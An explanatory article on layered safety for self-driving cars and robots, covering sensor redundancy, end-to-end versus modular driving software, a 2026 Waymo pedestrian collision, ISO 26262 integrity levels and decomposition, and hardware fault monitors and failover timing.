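# Layered safety architectures and safety standards for self-driving vehicles and robots

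## What a safety stack contains

A safety stack is the hardware, software and procedures that together keep a machine's risk acceptable. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and humanoid robots need one because much of their software is now learned from data, often in the form of neural networks. No one can confirm by inspecting a neural network that it will recognise every pedestrian, so engineers add other layers, such as duplicate sensors, computers that test themselves, independent software that can block a plan, backup brakes and people in a control room. They also document why they believe the whole system is safe enough, and standards bodies set requirements for much of this work.

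Some safety layers are outside the vehicle. NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, describes its own layers in *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They include a redundant vehicle platform, safeguards in the operating system, independent checks on the driving model, simulated test drives, and a laboratory that inspects what customers have built.

### From sensors to brakes

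Driving software runs a chain of steps many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings. Perception turns the measurements into a description, for instance "pedestrian, eight metres ahead, moving left". Prediction estimates where each person and vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a time for each point, and control converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. A warehouse robot or a humanoid runs much the same chain, but the commands go to wheel or joint motors.

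Robotaxis usually carry several kinds of sensor so that each can compensate for the others' weaknesses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each kind does in the company's driverless cars. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies three-dimensional shape. Cameras supply colour and text, so the software can tell a red light from a green one and read signs. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo also uses a detailed stored map as another input, which helps when visibility is poor.

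### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular design, engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate subsystems. Each has a clear technical goal, and engineers can usually trace a failure to the stage that caused it. The weakness is in how the subsystems connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module can score well on detection tests that have little to do with good planning, and that the summary it passes on leaves out information from the raw sensor data.

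An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single learned model that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Training then improves the whole model at once for the final goal of driving well. Early versions turned camera images directly into a steering angle. They learned by imitating human drivers, which led to a characteristic failure. Once the car drifted away from what the human drivers had done, it reached situations that were rare in the training data, and small errors could compound until it left the road or hit something.

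Several developers have moved toward end-to-end systems anyway. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Wayve trains one model for the entire driving task, and Tesla scrapped its older modular code. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the modular code had been much easier to debug, but said his team had found it very hard to write human values into explicit rules.

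Waymo's system falls between these two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder that uses both outputs to produce predictions and trajectories. Training signals flow through the whole system, as in an end-to-end model. But the system also outputs explicit objects, road features and trajectories, and a separate onboard validation layer tests each trajectory before the car follows it.

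Those explicit outputs matter for safety because they give a checker, an independent component that can block or replace what the main software proposes, something to check. If a model emits only a steering angle, the checker has little to compare with the laws of physics or the traffic code. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, made a related case against rivals' single-model systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. Waymo competes with the companies it is criticising, so his argument warrants some scepticism. The contrast is also less sharp than the labels suggest, because many current "end-to-end" systems keep object lists, occupancy maps or safety filters inside them, according to Guan and colleagues. A safety engineer therefore learns more from what an outside component can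 inspect than from the label.

### One collision, layer by layer

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a 9-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near a school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried into the road between that car and a Chevrolet Suburban. An empty Waymo robotaxi approaching at 17 mph braked and hit her near its front-right headlight, and she reported minor injuries, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so the braking had removed at least seven eighths of it.

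**Redundant sensors** make up for one another when one fails or performs badly, as when low sun blinds a camera. They could do little while a tall SUV blocked their view of the child. Waymo says its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge.

**Main software.** From that instant the learned components had to recognise a person, predict her path and plan to brake. At 17 mph a car travels 7.6 metres a second, so it covers about three quarters of a metre during each tenth of a second of processing. The fast part of Waymo's system does this work; Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control.

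The main software had also chosen the speed. Waymo's model estimates that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, but it assumes the same starting situation and doesn't address whether a careful driver would have passed the queue more slowly. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. When NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened its investigation, it noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it travels. Waymo's figures imply a fall of at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225, so a car that started at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her over the same braking distance. This arithmetic is rough and neither agency has made such a finding, but it shows how much a layer can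 contribute before an emergency begins.

If the planner had proposed continuing at 17 mph, Waymo's validation layer, which serves as the checker, should have rejected the trajectory. In their first accounts, neither Waymo nor the NTSB identified which component ordered the braking.

**Monitored computer.** All of this software depends on working processors, memory and power supplies. Hardware monitors check them for faults, and a second computer is ready to stop the vehicle if the main one fails.

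**Brakes.** A driverless car needs a second way to brake, because even a perfect plan can't stop the car if the brakes don't respond. In an ordinary car, the driver pressing the pedal is part of the backup.

**Fallback** behaviour brings the vehicle to a stable stop when it cannot continue its trip, for instance after a failure. No account of the Santa Monica case mentions a failure, and the car stopped in its lane almost at once.

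**Remote staff.** A Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International, classes giving such directions as remote assistance, in which a distant human supplies information or advice and the vehicle still does all the steering and braking. In one of its examples, an assistant looks through a stopped car's cameras, sees that the object ahead is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Remote driving, in which a person controls the vehicle in real time, is a separate category. The collision happened too quickly for an adviser in Michigan to prevent it, but remote staff can limit further harm after a crash.

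### Hazards, risks, faults and failures

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare but deadly event and a frequent but mild one can carry similar risk. The Korean course page *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces these definitions from ISO 26262, the main standard for automotive electronics. For its own purposes, the standard narrows "hazard" to harm that a malfunction could cause.

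A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, and a failure occurs when the part stops behaving as intended. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, places an error between the two, defining it as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. For example, a cracked solder joint in a wheel-speed sensor is a fault, the wrong speed reading it produces is an error, and if the brakes then release when they should hold, that is a failure.

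Nothing in the published accounts of the Santa Monica collision suggests a fault of this kind. The SUV blocked the view, and it would have done so even if the sensors were working perfectly. Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. Hazards that arise without a malfunction fall under a companion discipline called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO 21448 covers.

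Redundancy is also vulnerable to common-cause failures, in which one event disables several supposedly independent layers. ISO's vocabulary treats failures A and B as independent if the probability of both occurring together equals P(A) × P(B), and as dependent otherwise. If two independent sensors each fail on one trip in 1,000, both fail on one trip in a million. If they share a power supply that disables both on one trip in 10,000, double failures become about a hundred times as common, and better sensors would not prevent the ones caused by the power supply.

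### Who must act when something fails

Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its developer designed it to operate. An ODD can restrict roads, weather, speed or time of day. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that runs only within a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. A narrow ODD makes the safety problem smaller, but the vehicle then has to detect when conditions have moved outside the limits. Sometimes this requires judgement. J3016 describes a motorway system that needs visible lane lines, handles a short faded stretch by other means, and prompts a human to take over when the lines vanish for longer.

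The same document sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter most here:

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises it continuously.
- At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its ODD, but a person in the vehicle or at a remote station must be ready to take over on request.
- At Level 4 the system also handles its own fallback and needs nobody to rescue it. Waymo classes its robotaxis at this level.

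Level 5 would be Level 4 without the restriction to an ODD. The levels assign roles to the driver and the system but don't measure how well either performs them. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

The level of automation largely determines how much backup equipment a vehicle needs. According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, a Level 2 system must detect a failure and return control to the driver, while a Level 3 or 4 system must keep operating safely until it reaches a minimal risk condition. For a driverless vehicle, this condition is the stable stopped state it must reach when it cannot continue its trip.

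### When stopping is safe

A safe state is a condition with acceptable risk that a machine can enter after a failure. A fail-safe machine goes straight to its safe state when it detects a fault. A fail-operational machine has to keep working for a while, perhaps at reduced performance, because it cannot reach its safe state immediately.

For a driverless forklift, the safe state is usually standing still. The forklift moves slowly on a private floor, and designers can fit brakes that springs apply and electricity releases, so it stops automatically if it loses power. Stopping can still be dangerous if hard braking throws a load off the forks or the forklift blocks a fire exit.

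Stopping in the middle lane of a motorway can be dangerous. Traffic at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver who is not expecting a stationary car may have only a few seconds to respond. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), the joint edition of J3016, gives the example of a Level 4 motorway system that moves out of the active lanes before it stops. It also allows a stop in the current path, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

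ISO 26262 uses the term "emergency operation" for the interval between the fault and the safe state. Engineers must specify how long it can last before the risk becomes unreasonable. If reaching the hard shoulder takes ten seconds, then steering, braking, computing and electrical power must all keep working for at least ten seconds after the fault. Much of the cost of a driverless car's backup hardware comes from this requirement.

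Stopping safely is especially hard for a two-legged robot, because it stays upright only while its motors continuously correct its balance. Cutting the power, the classic emergency stop for factory machinery, makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Its designers must either keep the balancing system running through a failure or find a way to bring the robot down under control.

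### The main standards

No single standard covers all of this. J3016 defines terms but sets no safety requirements. The standards below do set them, or are meant to, and each addresses a different question.

| Standard | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | How do developers keep malfunctioning car electronics from creating unreasonable risk, and how much rigour (the integrity level) does each function need? |
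| ISO 21448 | Is the vehicle safe when nothing has malfunctioned but its sensors or software fall short, or people misuse it in foreseeable ways? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | What further work and evidence does a learned component in a road vehicle require? |
| UL 4600 | Does the safety case, the developer's structured argument that an autonomous product is acceptably safe, cover what it should? |
| IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 | How reliable must a safety function be in industrial equipment and machinery? |
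| ISO 3691-4 | What protection must a driverless industrial truck provide for people nearby? |
| ISO 10218 | How must manufacturers and installers protect people from industrial robots? |
| ISO 25785-1 project | What should apply to robots that stay upright only by actively balancing? |

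## How ISO 26262 and the industrial standards set integrity levels

An integrity level grades how much rigour and reliability a safety function needs. ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least demanding, to D. QM (quality management) sits below A and means that a carmaker's ordinary quality process is enough. Engineers determine the level through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) before detailed design. The level belongs to a hazard and to the requirements that follow from it, so "an ASIL D chip" means little until someone specifies what the chip has to prevent. Ward (2025), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, observes that people use the term too readily without that context.

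### The hazard analysis, step by step

Companies usually keep these analyses confidential. One public example, written for NHTSA, is *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), which analyses ordinary car brakes with anti-lock, traction and stability control. It uses the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, but the current edition keeps the same rating scheme.

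Engineers begin by defining the item, which is the system under analysis and the function it performs for the vehicle. ISO (2011) requires them to describe its purpose, operating modes, legal constraints and known failures, and to draw a boundary around it. The boundary can change the ASIL. For example, an unintended swerve may get a lower ASIL as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because a brake analysis assumes the driver can still correct the swerve by steering.

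Next they list malfunctions, often by applying guide words to each function. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which covers driverless vehicles moving around a depot, uses four: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. Applied to brakes, these give no braking, too much braking, too little braking, and braking that cuts in and out. Becker and colleagues combined a similar list with a separate study of unsafe control commands and identified nine hazards for the whole vehicle.

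How dangerous a malfunction is depends on when it happens, so the engineers pair each hazard with driving situations. Becker and colleagues built 201 of them from speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and the presence of pedestrians. Engineers then rate each pairing on three scales:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
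| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% could avoid it |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could avoid it |
| 4 | (no such class) | Over 10% of driving time | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, regardless of how reliable its parts are. Analysts assume the malfunction occurs and derive the design's permitted failure rate at the end.

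ISO 26262 provides a lookup table that turns the three ratings into an ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut that produces the same results by adding the class numbers. A total of 10, which is possible only with S3, E4 and C3, means ASIL D. A total of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM, and a zero on any scale also removes the need for an ASIL.

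The last step is to write a safety goal for each hazard, a top-level requirement that has the hazard's ASIL. Engineers then break the goals down into requirements for sensors, processors, software and power supplies. In the brake study, eight goals led to 198 such requirements.

### Two ratings from the brake study

Suppose a driver brakes hard at between 40 and 100 km/h, in heavy traffic with a few pedestrians nearby, but the car doesn't slow down and may hit another vehicle or a fixed object. Becker and colleagues rated the severity S3 because people could die. They rated exposure E4 because such driving makes up more than a tenth of driving time, and controllability C3 because a driver without brakes can do little. The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D. The safety goal is to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all operating conditions.

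Now suppose the driver swerves and brakes hard at over 100 km/h, and a fault keeps the stability control from helping, so the car rotates in a way the driver didn't intend. The crash could be just as deadly (S3) and is just as hard to avoid (C3), but drivers seldom make such manoeuvres, so the exposure is E2. The total is 8, which gives ASIL B, so a hazard that could kill can still get a low ASIL.

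Each hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any situation. Of the nine brake hazards, four were rated D, two C, two B and one QM. Unintended braking was rated D, so a driverless vehicle's safety layer can itself violate an ASIL D goal if it brakes hard for no reason.

The ratings are less exact than they look. For unintended acceleration at high speed in heavy traffic, one analyst chose C2 for controllability and another chose C3, and they never agreed. A difference of one class is enough to change the result by one ASIL.

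The study also assumed a hydraulic link between pedal and brakes that works without electronics, but some newer designs remove this link. Schrade, who studied brakes driven entirely by electric motors, concludes that they must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D. Steering is also moving away from mechanical links. ISO 19725, a 2026 standard for steering without one, sets five safety goals rated ASIL D or B, according to iTeh's *May 2026* (2026), but it covers only driving with a person's hands on the wheel.

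### Controllability without a driver

The third scale, controllability, is hard to apply when nobody is driving, as NHTSA found in a study of automated lane centring. The study rated an unexpected loss of the function ASIL B when an attentive driver was supervising, but ASIL D when the driver wasn't engaged and for automation Levels 3, 4 and 5. In one experiment the analysts reviewed, distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, while other research put the time to refocus on the road at around 10 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 306 metres in 10 seconds. For Levels 4 and 5, the analysts found no clear guidance in ISO 26262, so they assigned the most cautious controllability class, C3.

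With controllability fixed at C3, only lower severity or exposure can reduce the ASIL, and developers can influence both through the operational design domain. The depot study distinguishes speeds below 10 mph from speeds of 10 to 25 mph, and yards with restricted access from yards where people may walk anywhere. Lower speeds reduce the severity of harm, and restricted access reduces exposure by making encounters with pedestrians rarer.

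C3 isn't automatic, however, because controllability, in the definition that Becker and colleagues quote, depends on the reactions of "the persons involved", which can include passengers and people near the vehicle. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, relied on this for a driverless truck that shields roadworks on German motorways. The truck carries nobody, keeps to the hard shoulder and the lanes where traffic joins and leaves, and never exceeds 12 km/h. They rated obstacle detection, including detection of people, as QM because people can generally get out of the way of something so slow. The rating depends on that assumption, which would fail for a worker lying injured on the shoulder.

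The same project shows how a simple limit can remove the strictest requirement from complex software. The risk of the truck straying into the traffic lane originally imposed a high ASIL on its perception, control logic and actuators. The team then wrote a separate safety goal, rated ASIL D, that capped the steering angle. With the cap, the truck can only drift into the lane slowly, which gives other drivers more chance to react, so the goal of staying behind the lane marking fell to ASIL B.

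In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose two measures to make up for the absence of a driver. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition before a fault causes harm. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's movements before they have to commit to their own. The proposal grades transferability from T0, the best, to T3, and compares the grade claimed for the design with the grade that tests support in particular conditions. For instance, a truck with a fully redundant fallback might be graded T0 by design, but only T2 where parked cars block the shoulder and it can only stop in its lane. A two-grade gap invalidates the claim for that stretch of road unless the developer changes the design or excludes the stretch.

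The paper presents both measures as supplementary evidence and leaves the ASIL process unchanged. This seems right, because under ISO 26262 engineers rate an item without counting its internal safety mechanisms. If a good fallback lowered the ASIL, it would also lower the rigour required of the fallback.

### Design errors and random faults

The ASIL then sets requirements for two kinds of failure. Random hardware faults, such as a memory bit flipped by radiation, occur unpredictably, but their rate can be measured across many parts. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specifications, software or manufacturing, and recur whenever the same conditions do. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) includes both in the scope of functional safety. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* explains that a failure rate is little use for a design error. Adding an identical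 backup doesn't help either, because it contains the same mistake.

ISO 26262 therefore handles systematic failures through the development process, without estimating how often the software will fail. Its tables list methods for design, review and testing, and rate each method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither at each ASIL. The methods for the lowest levels include statement coverage, which checks that tests have run every line of code. For ASIL D, the standard highly recommends a much stricter measure, which checks that tests have shown each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. An assessor from outside the responsible department must also review the work.

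### The hardware targets

ISO 26262 sets three metrics for random hardware faults. The single-point fault metric is the share of the safety-related failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the safety goal by themselves, either because they are harmless alone or because a safety mechanism catches them. The latent fault metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that is free of hidden faults, which have no effect until a second fault occurs. An example of a hidden fault is a dead backup circuit that nobody has noticed. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average rate per hour at which hardware faults violate the safety goal.

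| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Violations per hour (PMHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target | No target |
| B (recommended) | at least 90% | at least 60% | under 10⁻⁷ |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | under 10⁻⁷ |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | under 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one violation in a hundred million hours. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulate 365 million hours a year, so a design exactly at the limit would produce three or four violations a year across the fleet for each such goal.

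Engineers often calculate the PMHF with a fault tree, which traces the violation down through AND and OR gates to individual component faults. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, from In Compliance Magazine, covers the method. Engineers can also simulate defects in a chip's circuits. *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes software that injects one defect at a time and checks whether the safety function fails.

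Texas Instruments (2021) estimates a safety-related failure rate of 19.08 FIT for one of its automotive network chips, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Failures that could violate a safety goal make up 3.67 FIT of this, so the single-point metric is 1 − 3.67 ÷ 19.08, or about 81%. The latent fault metric is about 90%. On its own, the chip would miss even the ASIL B single-point target, and its 3.67 FIT is more than a third of the 10 FIT that ASIL D allows for an entire safety goal. A carmaker could still use it in an ASIL D system, because the targets apply to the complete item and other components can detect corrupted messages from the chip.

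### SIL and PL in industry

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which grades functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Machine builders more often use ISO 13849-1, whose performance levels (PL) run from a to e. IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 both assign each level a range of dangerous failures per hour. The SIL figures below are for functions that operate continuously or often.

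| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | none |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | PL a |

By failure rate alone, ASIL D corresponds to SIL 4, although engineers commonly pair it with SIL 3 when they compare the required processes. No official conversion exists. The standards count failures differently and use different methods to set their levels. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that ISO 26262 combines how much a function must reduce the risk with how dependably it must do so, while IEC 61508 treats these as separate questions.

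The method in ISO 13849-1 is closer to the automotive one. Designers judge whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. Serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of escape require PL e. If a worker could realistically step aside, the requirement drops to PL d. Besides a low failure rate, each PL requires the circuit to meet conditions on its structure, self-tests and protection against common-cause failures.

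### Splitting a requirement between two channels

ASIL D is expensive to achieve and may be unachievable for a large neural network. Decomposition can get around this by dividing one safety requirement between two redundant elements. The rules are in Part 9 of the standard, which, according to ISO (2026), also covers the analysis of dependent failures. An ASIL D requirement may become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, each split adds up to 4.

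The split into D and QM is the important one for learned driving software. The main channel, which plans the route through traffic, needs no ASIL for this requirement, while a checker developed to ASIL D blocks any dangerous command. But the checker must meet the requirement alone. If it needs pedestrian positions, whatever supplies them must also meet ASIL D, which is the difficulty the split was supposed to remove. Decomposition also doesn't change the hardware targets, so the two channels together must still meet those for ASIL D.

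All of this depends on the channels being independent. Suppose each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the ASIL D limit, and an hourly test finds any channel that has failed. A failure then goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. Either channel can fail first, so the rate at which both are down together is

2 × 10⁻⁵ × (10⁻⁵ × 0.5) = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

Two mediocre channels thus beat the ASIL D limit by a factor of a hundred.

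Now suppose that 2% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures. Engineers call this share the beta factor. Shared failures alone now occur at

0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is 2,000 times the independent figure and 20 times the ASIL D limit. More frequent tests would hardly help, because the shared cause takes out both channels at the same instant. Making each channel ten times more reliable would still leave the pair at twice the limit if the share stayed at 2%. With the original channels, the share would have to be below 0.1%.

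Such a small share is very hard to confirm by observation. To be 95% confident that fewer than one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, engineers would have to record about 3,000 failures, none with a shared cause. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, that takes about 300 million hours of operation. Engineers therefore have to argue from the design that failures are independent, by searching for common power supplies, clocks, connectors, sensors, software libraries and sources of heat, and separating them.

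### The third edition

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but its replacement is now a formal draft. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on Part 5, which contains the hardware metrics, and Part 8 on October 14, 2026, so voting should close around January 6, 2027. The British standards body, BSI, is taking comments until December 7, 2026 on Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis and has a new title, "Product development at the item level". BSI's *AUE/32/1* also lists Part 9, which contains the decomposition rules, as open for comment.

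The publication date is uncertain. Ward's slides from January 2024 gave the last quarter of 2027 as likely. The consultancy Omnex forecast the second quarter of 2028 in its *Automotive Standards Update*, but it also expected the draft ballot to open about a year later than it did, so its publication forecast may also be too late.

UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would adapt the software requirements to machine learning, and said the edition needed to cover, among other topics, designs that keep working after a fault. The Part 8 draft still excludes nominal performance, or how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. It also exempts systems already under development when the edition comes out, so vehicles designed under the 2018 rules will remain on the road for years.

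## Hardware monitors and isolated safety computers

ISO 26262's hardware targets depend heavily on how many electronic failures the machine catches. ISO defines diagnostic coverage as the share of a part's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control (reproduced in Arteris' *Critical Safety Overview and Definitions*). If a processor has 500 dangerous failures in a billion hours, 90% coverage leaves 50 of them uncaught, and 99% leaves 5. Five is within the 10 that ASIL D allows for an entire safety goal, even though the processor fails just as often.

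### How quickly the machine must react

Detection helps only if the machine still has time to act. The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, according to the ISO 26262 definition quoted in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). Detection and reaction must both fit inside it:

time to detect + time to react < FTTI.

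At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a vehicle travels 2 m during every 100 ms of delay. A periodic test can miss a new fault for almost a full cycle, so Texas Instruments (2023) advises designers to match the frequency of their checks to the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). A driverless car on a motorway usually has to switch to backup equipment within the FTTI, because reaching the hard shoulder takes far longer.

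The FTTI depends on the hazard. Suppose a steering fault makes a car drift sideways at 1 m/s. If the car is half a metre from the lane marking, it crosses the marking after 500 ms, but it may not touch a vehicle in the next lane until 1.5 seconds after the drift begins. Choosing contact rather than the lane crossing as the start of the hazardous event triples the FTTI. *Process Improvements* notes that current practice leaves this choice to subjective judgement. ISO 26262 offers very little guidance on how to identify the interval and divide it up, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019).

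### What the monitors check

A lockstep processor runs the same instructions on two cores while a comparator checks that their outputs match. A dip in the supply voltage could disturb both cores in the same way, so one Texas Instruments design runs them two clock cycles apart and places them in separate areas of the chip. A mismatch doesn't show which core is wrong, so the system normally can't rely on either.

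Lockstep works best on small, predictable processors. Arm, which designs processor cores, says faster processors are much harder to run in lockstep because they are more complex and less deterministic. Arm describes an alternative in which the program runs twice, perhaps on different cores, and a small high-integrity processor compares the results.

Error-correcting code (ECC) protects memory by storing extra check bits with the data. On IGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, the memory controller keeps 2 bytes of check data for every 32 bytes, according to NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*. The controller can correct one wrong bit and detect two. With codes of this kind, the hardware can miss three or more wrong bits, or treat them as a single error and "correct" the data to another wrong value.

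ECC also can't help if the processor calculates a wrong number, because the controller generates matching check bits for that number when it stores it. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) studied such errors by simulating faults in the logic gates of a production-class graphics processor (GPU) for more than three million simulator hours. Some faults turned results into zeros, infinities or invalid numbers. When faults flipped bits, most flipped more than one, so tests that flip one bit at a time miss many of the errors a failing GPU can produce.

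A watchdog can detect a frozen processor, even one that produces no wrong values to catch. It runs a timer that software must reset at regular intervals, and it reports a fault if the reset doesn't arrive. Software stuck in a loop might keep resetting a simple timer, so stricter watchdogs also reject early resets or require the software to calculate an answer.

Built-in self-tests check for hidden faults, such as a dead comparator in a lockstep processor, by running known patterns through memory and logic. The test in NVIDIA's *IST* runs when the vehicle starts, takes control of the entire chip and is meant to reach at least 90% coverage, for ASIL B. On Infineon's microcontrollers, a start-up test covers only the safety-related logic, about 8% to 10% of the chip's one-bit storage elements, and a test at switch-off covers all the logic. A robotaxi that runs for 20 hours between restarts would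 get either test only once in that time.

Bad voltage, overheating or an unsteady clock can disrupt many circuits at once. Voltage and temperature sensors compare their readings with fixed limits. Checking a clock requires a second clock, because a slow clock would also time its own test slowly. A Texas Instruments circuit uses two counters to count pulses from separate clocks and signals an error if a clock is out of specification.

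Sensor data can arrive corrupted, late, twice or not at all, so the sender attaches a checksum, a counter and often a timestamp. If the link repeats an old message, the checksum still matches but the counter hasn't advanced. These checks can't detect that a bump has turned a camera by two degrees, because the camera's messages are still valid. *FaultGene* (2026), which tests driving computers connected to a simulator, injects shifted sensor positions as well as late data and bit flips in the processors.

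### From a corrupted memory cell to the brakes

If one bit flips in the memory that holds a neural network on IGX Thor, the hardware corrects it when the software next reads that cell or a background scan reaches it. The safety island, a small separate computer on the same chip, logs the event, and the robot keeps operating.

If two bits have flipped, the hardware can't recover the value. It reports the error to a safety manager circuit, which passes it to the island. The island triggers a system reset, and on restart the boot software excludes the damaged page of memory from use. The reset stops the software from using bad data, but it also takes the computer controlling the machine offline, so something outside the chip has to take over.

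In NVIDIA's automotive design, an external safety microcontroller starts that handover. NVIDIA's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps* describes two links between the microcontroller and the Thor chip. Thor switches an error pin on and off continuously, and the microcontroller checks the pin every millisecond. A dead chip or a broken wire might produce a steady "OK" voltage, but it can't produce this changing signal. The island and the microcontroller also exchange protected messages every 10 ms. If the island reports a critical error, the microcontroller's software starts the failover. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 cm between pin checks and 20 cm between messages.

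A frozen GPU usually takes longer to detect, because the watchdog has to wait until a result is clearly overdue. The budget below is for a hypothetical car with an FTTI of 400 ms. Only the 10 ms figure comes from NVIDIA.

| Step | Delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog runs out | 100 ms | 2.0 m |
| Island's report reaches the microcontroller | up to 10 ms | 0.2 m |
| Backup computer takes control | 50 ms | 1.0 m |
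| Brakes build up force | 150 ms | 3.0 m |
| Total | 310 ms | 6.2 m |

This leaves 90 ms to spare. With a watchdog setting of 255 ms, the total would be 465 ms, 65 ms too late. NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes* gives 255 ms as the limit for what appears to be the island's watchdog timer on Thor, compared with 512 ms on the older Orin chip. With a very short setting, however, a busy GPU that is merely running late could trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

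The reporting path can also fail. On Orin, the error-reporting software for two types of storage can queue only one error, so a minor error can make the software lose a critical one. NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting* suggests treating every error from those devices as the most serious kind. STMicroelectronics builds a fault-collection unit into its chip that can put the chip into a safe state without the processor, but warns that the unit and the rest of the reaction path can develop hidden faults.

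A hardware safety mechanism may also lack the software it needs. NVIDIA's *Open Items* (2025) states that one Linux release of its driving software did not support handling memory errors. Meng's *DDR Inline ECC Error Injection and Validation Guide* explains that even when the software is in place, turning ECC on doesn't show that the system will detect, report and handle a memory fault correctly. Engineers have to inject errors and trace them through to the system's response.

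### Keeping AI workloads away from safety functions

Driving computers often run large AI models and safety functions on one chip. When functions with different integrity levels share a system, ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference, meaning a fault in a less critical function must not spread to a more critical one. This requirement is weaker than independence, which also rules out common-cause failures.

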